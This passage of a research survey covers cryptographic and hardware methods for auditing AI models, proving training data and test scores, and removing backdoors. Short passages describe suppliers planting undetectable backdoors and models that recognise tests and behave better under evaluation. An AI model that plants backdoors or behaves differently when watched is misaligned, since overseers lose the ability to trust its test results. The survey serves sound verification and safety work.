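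It therefore matters who keeps the machine during an audit. If the developer keeps it, the weights face no extra risk because the developer already has them, but the developer could use physical access to extract the auditor's questions or forge the score. If the auditor keeps it, the questions are safe but the weights are exposed. A neutral data centre removes both parties' easy access but adds a third party that each has to trust.

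The choice also depends on how long each secret must last. An auditor can retire test questions after one use, unless the questions themselves contain dangerous knowledge, but stolen weights stay useful as long as the model does. For most tests, it therefore seems better to leave the machine with the developer and guard it against tampering.

### Seals, open designs and rival makers

One way to guard the machine is to put it in a tamper-evident enclosure, a case that nobody can open without leaving a trace or triggering an alarm. A stricter design destroys the chip when it detects an intrusion. If the case only shows traces of tampering, the auditor must inspect it before accepting the score, and a developer who doesn't mind getting caught can still steal the questions. Participants at the AViD workshop didn't expect to rule out physical tampering, but they hoped several layers of protection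 would make it hard to do covertly.

Open chip designs can reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. If the plans are public, outside engineers can look for weaknesses and hidden functions, and they may be able to prove mathematically that parts of the design are correct. They would still need evidence that the factory built what the plans show, which they could get, for example, by taking apart a random sample of chips.

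A verifier can also require matching results from chips by rival makers. Suppose three makers' chips each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker can forge a matching score only by breaking all three, which has a probability of about 0.01%. But if each chip holds the full weights, the chance that at least one chip leaks them is about 14%.

Additive shares can reduce that risk. The developer could split the weights into shares held by chips from two makers, and the chips would run a multi-party computation on them. An attacker who broke only one chip would get random numbers. But multi-party computation adds messages and delays, so this approach would suit only small models or short tests.

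### Choosing between encryption and hardware

| | Multi-party computation | Homomorphic encryption | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for 7 to 8 billion weights | Minutes per token, gigabytes of messages | Half a minute to several minutes per token | About 10% slower on the same processor, and roughly twice the price |
| Who could learn the secrets | Parties that collude | Whoever has the decryption key | Whoever breaks the chip or controls its keys |
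| Evidence of which model ran | Usually none | None | An attestation |
| Main assumption | Enough parties stay independent, and usually all follow the rules | Certain mathematical problems are hard | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has tampered with the machine |

Trusted hardware is the only one of the three that is practical for long written answers, and even it can't yet handle the largest models well. Encryption makes sense when the test is short, the model is small and a leak would do lasting harm. Breaking the encryption would take a mathematical advance or a stolen key, whereas a lone attacker with access to the building may be able to defeat a chip's protections.

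An auditor with secret test questions about biological weapons could combine homomorphic encryption with attested hardware. The developer would run the model on the encrypted questions inside attested hardware on its own premises, so the weights would never leave. If someone compromised the chip, the score might be false, but the questions would remain encrypted.

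## Proving how a model was trained

People ask trainers to prove three things. A customer who pays for a training run wants proof that the weights came from the agreed procedure. A hospital that supplied patient records wants proof that the trainer used them. A regulator worried about biological weapons wants proof that the trainer used no undeclared data.

The regulator's claim is the hardest to establish, because the auditor can't examine data it doesn't know about. Repeating every training step exactly, from a random starting point, would settle all three claims, since no other data could then have affected the weights. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits. Practical methods therefore repeat or prove only part of the run.

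### Proof of learning

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a way to settle who trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which data it used between them. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Rounding differences between machines prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts a gap that is small compared with how far the weights moved between those checkpoints.

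The method only had to stop cheats who use less computation than honest training requires. This limit is reasonable for disputes over ownership, because someone who steals a model wants to avoid the cost of training one. Other researchers later showed that false records could pass the original checks.

### Proof of training data

A trainer hiding forbidden data might gladly spend more than the original run cost. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. Suppose an honest trainer runs procedure $P^*$ on data $D^*$ and gets weights $W^*$ and a record $J^*$, which consists of the checkpoints. The verifier $V$ should accept this record:

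$$\Pr[V(D^*, P^*, J^*, W^*) \text{ accepts}] \ge 1 - \delta_1.$$

Now suppose a dishonest trainer reports different data $D \ne D^*$ for the same weights, with any procedure $P$ and record $J$ it can feasibly compute. The verifier should reject:

$$\Pr[V(D, P, J, W^*) \text{ rejects}] \ge 1 - \delta_2.$$

Both error probabilities should be far below one half. These conditions correspond to completeness and soundness, but Choi and colleagues don't prove that their tests meet them. They call the tests a first proposal for others to attack.

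A protocol of this kind has to rule out records of training that never happened. It also has to stop the trainer from finding a second dataset that would lead to the same weights. Retraining a few segments helps detect invented records but not a second dataset, so the protocol must restrict some of the trainer's choices before the run starts.

### A seed that depends on the data

The trainer hashes each of its documents $d_1, \dots, d_a$, joins the hashes together, adds a number $s_{\text{rand}}$ of its own choice and hashes the result:

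$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

A public random number generator turns the seed $s$ into the initial weights and the order of the documents. The trainer must not train on the last documents in this order, which serve as a validation set. The number $s_{\text{rand}}$ lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Blum's coin flip would also give a seed that the trainer can't control, but that seed wouldn't depend on the data.

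If the trainer later changes even one comma in a document, the seed changes and puts the documents in a completely different order. A trainer who declares false data must therefore also declare a false order, which won't match the checkpoints. The auditor needs only the documents' hashes to recompute the seed.

### The memorisation test

To check the order, the auditor uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. A language model's loss $L$ on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as the average loss on the validation set $D_v$ minus the loss on $d$:

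$$M(d, W) = \operatorname{average}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W).$$

If the average validation loss is 3.2 and the loss on $d$ is 3.0, then $M$ is 0.2. If $M$ was −0.1 at the previous checkpoint, it has risen by 0.3, which suggests that the trainer used $d$ between the two checkpoints. One document is weak evidence, because some texts are easier to predict than others, so the auditor looks at many.

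Suppose the auditor takes 100 documents that the declared order places just before a checkpoint, and counts how many have a larger jump than the median document in the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, the count should be about 50. The chance of getting 70 or more would be about 1 in 25,000, so a count that high is strong evidence for the declared order.

A similar comparison gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The auditor finds the threshold that 10% of jumps in the validation set fall below. If the trainer skipped half of a segment, the skipped documents should behave like validation documents, so at least 5% of the segment should fall below the threshold. If only 2% does, the trainer skipped at most about 20%. A high limit is a reason to retrain the segment, but doesn't by itself prove cheating.

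### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. On average, memorisation of each segment of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a different data order, but persisted when the model went through the data twice.

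They also tested Pythia, a family of models whose developer, EleutherAI, had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in the version with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million, which is encouraging because regulators care about much larger models. The effect seems to weaken near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

With a 1% sample of the data, the test for skipped data could tell honest segments from segments where the trainer had left out as little as 5%. The combined tests also caught all the practical attacks that researchers had published against proof of learning.

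The audit costs little because the auditor checks only a 1% sample. For each sampled position, the auditor computes four losses, each of which takes about a third of the computing needed to train on the same text. The total is four-thirds of 1%, or about 1.3%, of the original computing, which is $1.3 million for a $100 million run. This excludes retraining, and repeating one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add another 5.6%.

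### Why small omissions escape

A 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing any particular document. Even if the auditor samples a document that the trainer skipped, its jump may look the same as that of a document the trainer used. The test adds up weak evidence from many documents, so it can't establish whether a particular one was in the training data.

Data missing from the declaration is a bigger problem, because the auditor can't compute the loss on a text it doesn't have. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added code amounting to 5% of one training segment. The memorisation test missed it, but the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining the segment confirmed that something was wrong. However, 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, and a few papers on weapons would be far smaller. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests would miss a modest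 addition to a few segments, and that they can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour).

The method also requires the trainer to show the verifier its data, code and weights, so it would need a secure facility that both sides trust. And it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The data from those attempts doesn't exist before training starts, so the trainer can't derive a seed from it. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

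### Cryptographic proofs of a training step

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted facility and check every operation instead of a sample. It has to cover the forward pass, the gradients (how each weight affects the error) and the update. Computing the gradients mostly takes more matrix products. If a layer computes $C = AB$, and $G$ is the gradient for $C$, then the gradients for $A$ and $B$ are $GB^{T}$ and $A^{T}G$, where $T$ means swapping rows and columns. The prover can therefore use sum-check again, but it has about three times as many products to prove as for the forward pass alone.

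In 2023, Garg and colleagues defined a proof of training as one showing that a committed model is the result of running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. They tested such a proof on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), proving one pass over 262,144 examples took 72 seconds, including the training itself, and produced a 350 MB proof.

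Kaizen (2024) extended such proofs to neural networks and kept the proof under 2 MB by combining the proofs of successive steps. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image network. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days to prove. An earlier system, *zkDL* (2023), took less than a second per step on a network of similar size. The times aren't directly comparable, because zkDL ran on a GPU and proved the training of a different network, but they suggest that a step can be proved in less than 15 minutes.

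Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is easier to prove. In the popular LoRA method, the trainer freezes each large weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 8 numbers wide, the trainer learns 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The frozen weights need only one commitment for the whole run.

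VeriLoRA proves one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on one GPU. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reran the system with 2,048 tokens of input and measured 327 seconds. For a model with 7 billion weights, the proof took about 11,000 times as long as the step itself, whereas VeriLoRA's developers had reported about 1,000 times. At 250 seconds per step, proving a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would still take only about three days. That could be acceptable to a customer who wants evidence that a firm fine-tuned a model as agreed, but the proof doesn't show how the original model was trained.

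Once a trainer has proved that committed weights came from committed data, an auditor can ask further questions about that data. In ZkAudit, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the auditor chooses a function, such as a count of the documents that a filter flags as dangerous, and the trainer proves its result without revealing the data. The training procedure is harder to keep secret. Balan and colleagues note that proofs of training normally reveal this procedure, often a trade secret, because the verifier has to know which program the proof is about.

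### The dispute over large models

Fine-tuning accounts for a small part of the computing used to train a leading model. Most proposals to regulate training concern pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on companies whose models take more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, and regulators rely on companies to report how many operations they used.

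Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about $5 \times 10^5$. At that rate, proofs for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design would add only 2 to 10% to the cost of training. It works as follows:

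1. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to its dataset, initial weights and a detailed specification of the procedure. The specification stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During training, the trainer hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step and publishes the roots. A device on the network separately records hashes of the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't simply invent a run that never took place.
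4. Once the record is fixed, the auditor chooses random steps and random values within them. The trainer reruns those parts from saved weights and proves that the chosen values match the specification, the published roots and the recorded traffic.

The trainer produces these proofs by running a public checking program with the specification as a secret input. The program is the same for every model. The auditor sees only a hash of the specification and checks the proof, which shows that the program accepted. This avoids the loss of secrecy that Balan and colleagues describe.

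### Proving the chip's own arithmetic

Earlier proofs of training cover a version of the model converted to whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this unacceptable for training, because the proof is meant to show what the chips actually did. The chips use floating-point numbers, each made up of a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, which are all whole numbers. Their proof would describe the chip's multiplication, addition and rounding as equations between these whole numbers, with about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

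This rules out the most efficient checks. Freivalds' test compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, but rounding makes the two differ slightly even when $C$ is correct, so the verifier would reject honest results. The auditor instead checks 4,605 random entries of a matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$, but if only one entry is wrong, the auditor would almost always miss it.

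The chips must also produce exactly the same result when the trainer reruns a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of this on eight H100s training a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Most of the other figures are estimates for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, assuming the training run costs $100 million.

| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making results repeatable | 1.6% extra time with 2,048-token texts, 8.2% with 8,192 | Measured on the smaller model |
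| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated, assuming faster software than they tested |
| Proving one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| All proofs for a run of 100,000 steps | $326,000 | Calculated for one mix of mostly small checks |
| Time to a deployable prototype | About 36 months | Forecast |

The measurement leaves out tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips. Developers commonly use it for the largest models. In the researchers' tests, combining the chips' results in a repeatable way cut communication speed by 64 to 89%. The researchers expect custom software to fix this, but nobody has written it for this purpose.

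Xia and colleagues describe a similar working system with higher overhead. It commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats random parts of the fine-tuning in trusted hardware, without zero-knowledge proofs. The system slowed training by 11 to 36%, so I consider 2% optimistic, and 10% plausible only if the missing software works.

### Two figures for different tasks

The estimates of $5 \times 10^5$ and 2 to 10% are consistent because they describe different amounts of checking. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues adds little computation because it proves very little of the run. They assume that a GPU can prove a million equations a second. At 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, the GPU could prove about 11,000 of these operations a second, while an H100 performs roughly 200 trillion a second during training. Proving the whole run this way would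 take more than ten billion times as much GPU time as the training, which is far worse than the estimate they set out to beat.

Even a "full-step" proof checks only a sample of the values within a step, and giving every step such a proof would cost $1.4 billion. The $326,000 budget instead pays for 10,610 checks, of which 10,000 cover a single operation each and 10 cover a full step. If the auditor picks steps at random, any particular step has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one of these checks. The $10^{-20}$ figure applies to one matrix that the auditor has chosen to examine, not to the run as a whole.

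Sampling gives much stronger evidence about the total amount of training than about whether any single batch contained forbidden text. If a trainer secretly uses $\alpha$ times the declared data, spread evenly through the run, then $Q$ random checks of the input detect the excess with probability $1 - \alpha^{-Q}$. Seven checks have a 99% chance of exposing a trainer who used twice the declared data, and 49 checks have the same chance for one who used 10% more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking whether a run stayed under a computing limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

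### Doubts and open problems

Several researchers doubted that general proofs could ever suit training. Shavit, who helped devise the memorisation test, wrote in 2023 that such techniques couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. In forum comments on an earlier plan for verified training, the pseudonymous tjade273 objected that requiring proofs would cancel the benefit of a fast chip, since proving a computation takes many orders of magnitude longer than running it. tjade273 conceded that a proof designed specifically for training might be faster, but said that developing one would take substantial advances in cryptography. Sampling avoids this objection because it doesn't try to prove the whole computation.

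Liang and colleagues also consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques. Their system proves only how well the finished model does on texts that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. It does not prove how the trainer got those weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The one they consider riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation in the chip's own arithmetic, which nobody has done for a full language model. Another is matching the recorded network traffic to the model's intermediate results, because the software that sends the data has no fixed public format. Hardware faults are also a problem. The researchers estimate that a run of this size would have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, any of which could look like cheating. The design also doesn't yet cover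 mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which are common at the frontier.

Baker and colleagues put more weight on other approaches, such as repeating random segments of training on a small cluster that both sides have secured. This avoids the extra computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, but detecting data and code designed to fool the check is still an unsolved problem.

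### What would settle it

The two sides have named different tests. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would consider it a success to produce a proof for a transformer with at least a million weights, with gradients that match the GPU's to the last bit. They would also accept a demonstration that some fundamental obstacle prevents this, in which case they say they would have to redesign the protocol. tjade273 considers a scheme useful only if proving compliance takes no more than slightly longer than the computation itself. Baker and colleagues want pilot projects, after which teams as capable as intelligence agencies would try to break the system.

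A model with a million weights is about 400,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3.1 model, so success at that size would show that the arithmetic can work but reveal little about the overhead. A more informative test would train a model with several billion weights across many machines under the full protocol, with an outside team paid to slip undeclared data into the run. A regulator could then use the smallest amount that the team could hide to judge which claims about training data the method can support.

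## Proving test results of a hidden model

A developer that can't prove how it trained a model may still be able to prove how well the finished model does on a test. In zkLLMPoT, the October 2026 system by Liang and colleagues, the proof covers only forward passes, so its cost doesn't grow with the length of the training run. The weights stay secret, but both sides know the architecture and the test items. The protocol has a fixed order:

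1. The auditor chooses a measure $\mathcal{L}$ and a range of acceptable results. The developer turns the architecture and the measure into a circuit.
2. The developer commits to the weights $W$.
3. The auditor picks the test items $S$ and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the items and proves that the result is $v = \mathcal{L}(f_W(S))$.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if $v$ is within the range.

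The default measure is the model's loss on the auditor's texts. If the model gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is

$$-(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25 + \ln 0.8) = 2.30.$$

Other measures require changes only to the last part of the circuit. For a fairness test, the auditor compares the loss on two sets of texts. An unusually low loss on a single text suggests that the model memorised it. For a safety test, the auditor can measure the probability that the model assigns to a refusal after a dangerous request. The auditor supplies the wording of the refusal, so a model that refuses in other words could score badly. To score the model's own answers, the developer would also have to prove that the model generated them.

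### Why the auditor picks the items last

Suppose the auditor sends 500 questions before the developer commits. The developer can train the model on the answers until it gets every question right, then commit to that version. The proof would be valid, because the committed weights score 100%, but the model might be no better than before on any other question.

Committing first helps only if the test questions are new to the developer. If the auditor draws them from a public collection and the developer has trained on a tenth of it, a model that can answer 60% of new questions will score about 64%. The developer also sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. Attested hardware is better suited to questions that must stay secret.

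The auditor has to choose the measure early for a similar reason. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on biomedical text cut a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss on text like its original training data from 1.19 to 1.63. A developer who could choose the measure afterwards could prove the improvement without revealing the increased loss.

### What the timings cover

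Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. For a model with 13 billion weights, it takes 131 seconds. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The developer also needs 138 to 206 seconds to commit to one of the smaller models, but only once per model.

Nobody has timed a complete audit with this system. Liang and colleagues timed a transformer's main operations separately, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the times. A complete run on a real model could take longer. Even at the reported speed, proving results on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each would take about 14 hours for one of the smaller models, unless some of the work can be shared between proofs.

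For multiple-choice tests, FlashProve may already be the better tool, because each question needs only one output token. For a model with 400 billion weights, one H100 could prove the answers to 1,000 short questions in about 2.6 hours, at FlashProve's batch speed of about 9 seconds per request. The score would apply to the whole-number version of the model.

Unlike FlashProve, zkLLMPoT uses Pedersen commitments, so a large quantum computer could forge a score, though it couldn't recover the weights from an old proof.

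### Earlier verifiable evaluations

Researchers had earlier proved the test scores of smaller models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combined proofs of a private model's answers into a certificate of its accuracy or fairness on a public dataset. Users could check the certificate without access to the weights. But the developer could have trained on the public dataset, a weakness that the order of steps in zkLLMPoT addresses.

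*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, introduced ZkAudit, which also covers the training data. An auditor can therefore check things that can't be determined from test scores, such as whether the data contained a particular document. The proof of each answer includes the hash of the weights, so the developer can't switch to a different model from the one in its proof of training. However, Liang and colleagues list a time of 328 seconds per training step for an image network with only 3.5 million weights. ZkAudit also doesn't protect against tampering with the data before the developer commits to it.

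*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence other people must be able to check again later. For services with heavy traffic, it recommends proofs of a random sample, or trusted hardware if the parties are willing to trust the manufacturer.

### From a score to safety

Suppose a developer proves that its model gave no harmful answers to 3,000 test requests. To conclude that the model is safe, one also has to accept four premises:

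- The public service runs the model that the developer tested.
- The test requests represent the ones that the model will get in use.
- The measure captures harm.
- The model behaves in use as it does under test.

Cryptography can support the claim about the public service well, since the provider can prove that its answers come from the same committed weights.

**Representative requests.** Cryptography helps only with sampling the requests. The developer or auditor can prove that agreed random numbers selected the 3,000 requests from a committed collection. If the model failed on 0.1% of that collection, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. For the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million requests. At FlashProve's speed and $3 an hour for an H100, the proofs for short requests would cost about $23,000,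 so writing the requests and grading the responses would probably be the bigger obstacle.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to the collection. People looking for a weakness don't choose requests at random, and they can try thousands of variations on one that nearly worked. Users may also find uses for the model that nobody thought of when assembling the collection.

A developer can prove that a particular grading model gave a particular grade, as Liao and colleagues do for reward models, but it can't prove that the grade was right. For example, a grader meant to detect dangerous instructions might pass ten answers that each look harmless but amount to dangerous instructions when combined.

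Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that others could confirm or refute. She worries that discussion of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science. Her objection applies to most claims about whether a model is under control, though not to a narrow claim such as a score on a chemistry test.

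**Behaviour in use.** A model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. The news aggregator PulseAugur reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this concern when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra adds that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment benchmarks. Encrypting the test questions hides them from the company but not from the model, which has to process them.

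An auditor could avoid the risk of a model recognising a test by grading real conversations instead. The company would make a cryptographic commitment to each day's log, the auditor would pick random entries, and the company would prove the grades of those answers without revealing the conversations. The sample would represent actual use. But the results would cover only past conversations, and a model that would misbehave only when a rare opportunity arose could still pass.

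### Removing a flaw without finding it

A supplier can also plant such an exception on purpose. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a supplier can give some kinds of models a backdoor that no feasible testing can find.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a tax authority that buys a model to detect fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but the supplier sells tax evaders a way to respell their addresses so that the model approves their returns. A proof of the 90% score would be valid even though the supplier can help evaders get past the model.

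Their defence removes the backdoor without looking for it. It builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting programs that are right on most inputs. Suppose the right answer is always $7x$ modulo 101, but the user knows only that it is some fixed multiple of the input $x$, modulo 101. The supplier's model is right everywhere except at $x = 20$, where it gives 0 instead of 39.

To get the answer for 20, the user picks a random number, say 33, and queries the model on 33 and on $20 - 33$, which is 88 modulo 101. The model returns 29 and 10, which add up to 39. The user gets the right answer without querying the model on 20 or knowing that its answer there is wrong.

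Each question on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. So if the model is wrong on at most 10% of inputs, the chance that either of the two answers is wrong is at most 20%, whichever inputs the attacker chose. Repeating this 25 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the risk of error to less than 1 in 1,000. An attacker could overcome this only by corrupting many more inputs, which would make the model visibly inaccurate.

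Asking about inputs close to 20 would be much less safe. Some defences against manipulated inputs combine a model's answers to slightly altered copies of the input, but a supplier who plants a backdoor can corrupt the answers to all nearby inputs while barely affecting the model's overall accuracy.

### Models with real-number inputs

The subtraction trick can fail for ordinary decimal numbers, because $x - u$ may fall outside the range on which the model is accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues found another way to choose the questions when the right answer depends linearly on $n$ input numbers. The user picks two points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point on its own is uniformly random over the whole range of inputs. If the model outputs 26 at a distance of 8 from the input and 30 at a distance of 10, the straight line through these values gives 10 at the input. The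 user repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs don't matter.

Picking the points evenly along the line would be a mistake, because too many of them would be near the centre. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only about one point in $10^{30}$ lies within half the radius of the centre, but half of the points picked evenly along a radius would lie there. An attacker could then corrupt a tiny region around the centre and affect many of the user's questions.

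Extending the line magnifies small errors. In the example, errors of 0.1 in the two answers can shift the result by 0.9. For most points, the general guarantee requires the model to be $20n$ times as accurate as the answer the user wants. With 50 inputs, that is 1,000 times. In return, the user needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't depend on $n$.

If the noise in the true answers is harmless, a refined version magnifies errors by a factor that grows roughly as $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, but it needs some labelled examples. This version also prevents the attacker from shifting the average result. Another version handles polynomials of degree $d$ by using $d + 1$ points on each line, but the errors grow much faster.

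### Rebuilding a model from its large components

For some models with yes-or-no inputs, the user can rebuild the entire model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities. A parity is 1 if an even number of the inputs in a given set are "yes", and −1 otherwise.

Suppose every nonzero weight in the true function has a size of at least 0.3. If the supplier's model has a mean squared error of at most 0.0025, each of its weights is within 0.1 of the true one. Parities in the true function therefore have weights of size at least 0.2 in the supplier's model, while the others have weights of size at most 0.1. A known algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model, and the user re-estimates their weights from trustworthy data.

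Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, whether or not it has a backdoor, so the supplier has practically no influence on the rebuilt model. This is what Goldwasser and colleagues mean by security. They require the rebuilt model to be accurate on average and essentially the same as one the user could have obtained without the supplier, but they allow it to be wrong on some inputs.

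### When removal works

The supplier's model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with random labelled examples. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range and that the true answers are close to a function of a known simple form. The user generally has to take this last assumption on trust, but it is about the world, not the supplier.

Without such structure, the answers to some questions give no information about the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that removing a backdoor can then take about as much data as training a new model. Their theorems don't cover language models, and nobody has found a comparable rule that links the right answer to a question with the right answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help real-world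 models.

All of these methods need only the model's answers, so a customer could use them on a model with secret weights. But the theorems assume that one fixed function gives all the answers. A dishonest service that saw both points on a line could guess which input mattered and change its later answers. A commitment to the weights, together with a proof that each answer came from them, would prevent this.

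### Evaluators inside the company

Current evaluations of the most powerful models rely mainly on people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic said it was giving this access because it can't publish some safety-relevant information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. OpenAI made access agreements with outside evaluators in November.

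Sizov reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The company can't block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

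Such evaluators can examine the premises that no proof covers. For one review, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) concluded that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. A proof that Anthropic had counted the responses correctly wouldn't have exposed this problem.

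The public then has to trust the evaluators and the process that selected them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, which will be hard to ensure while companies pay for much of the work.

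Readers may also see little of the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Cryptography could make such redactions easier to check. Anthropic could publish a commitment to each redacted passage, and METR could confirm that it matched what its researchers had seen. If a regulator or court later obtained the passage, it could verify that nobody had changed the text. Anthropic could also prove that a redacted number was below a stated limit without revealing the number.

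Such proofs would not settle disagreements about what the evidence means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR, which had seen the private version of the risk report, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

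## Checking the answers of an AI that is not trusted

A model with a good test score, even a proved one, can still give a wrong answer. But some answers come with evidence that the user can check directly. The user then doesn't need to know which model produced the answer, how its developer trained it or whether it was trying to deceive anyone. The AI is the prover, and the verifier is a person or program that might never have found the answer alone.

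### Proofs checked by Lean

Mathematics is the clearest case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no feasible method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

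The proof also came in a version for Lean, which checks every logical step. Readers can therefore accept the theorem without following the argument or trusting OpenAI's model, as long as they trust Lean and understand the formal statement. Fewer than half of the 722 papers had any Lean code. OpenAI warned that some of the other results could have problems (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Mathematicians have since found a sign error that led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

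As with FlashProve's Lean proofs, a person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He replaced the equation with a subtraction of natural numbers, which in Lean stops at zero, so $6 - 20$ is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore counted as a solution for 20 and every other even number from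 6 up, and the proof passed all six checks.

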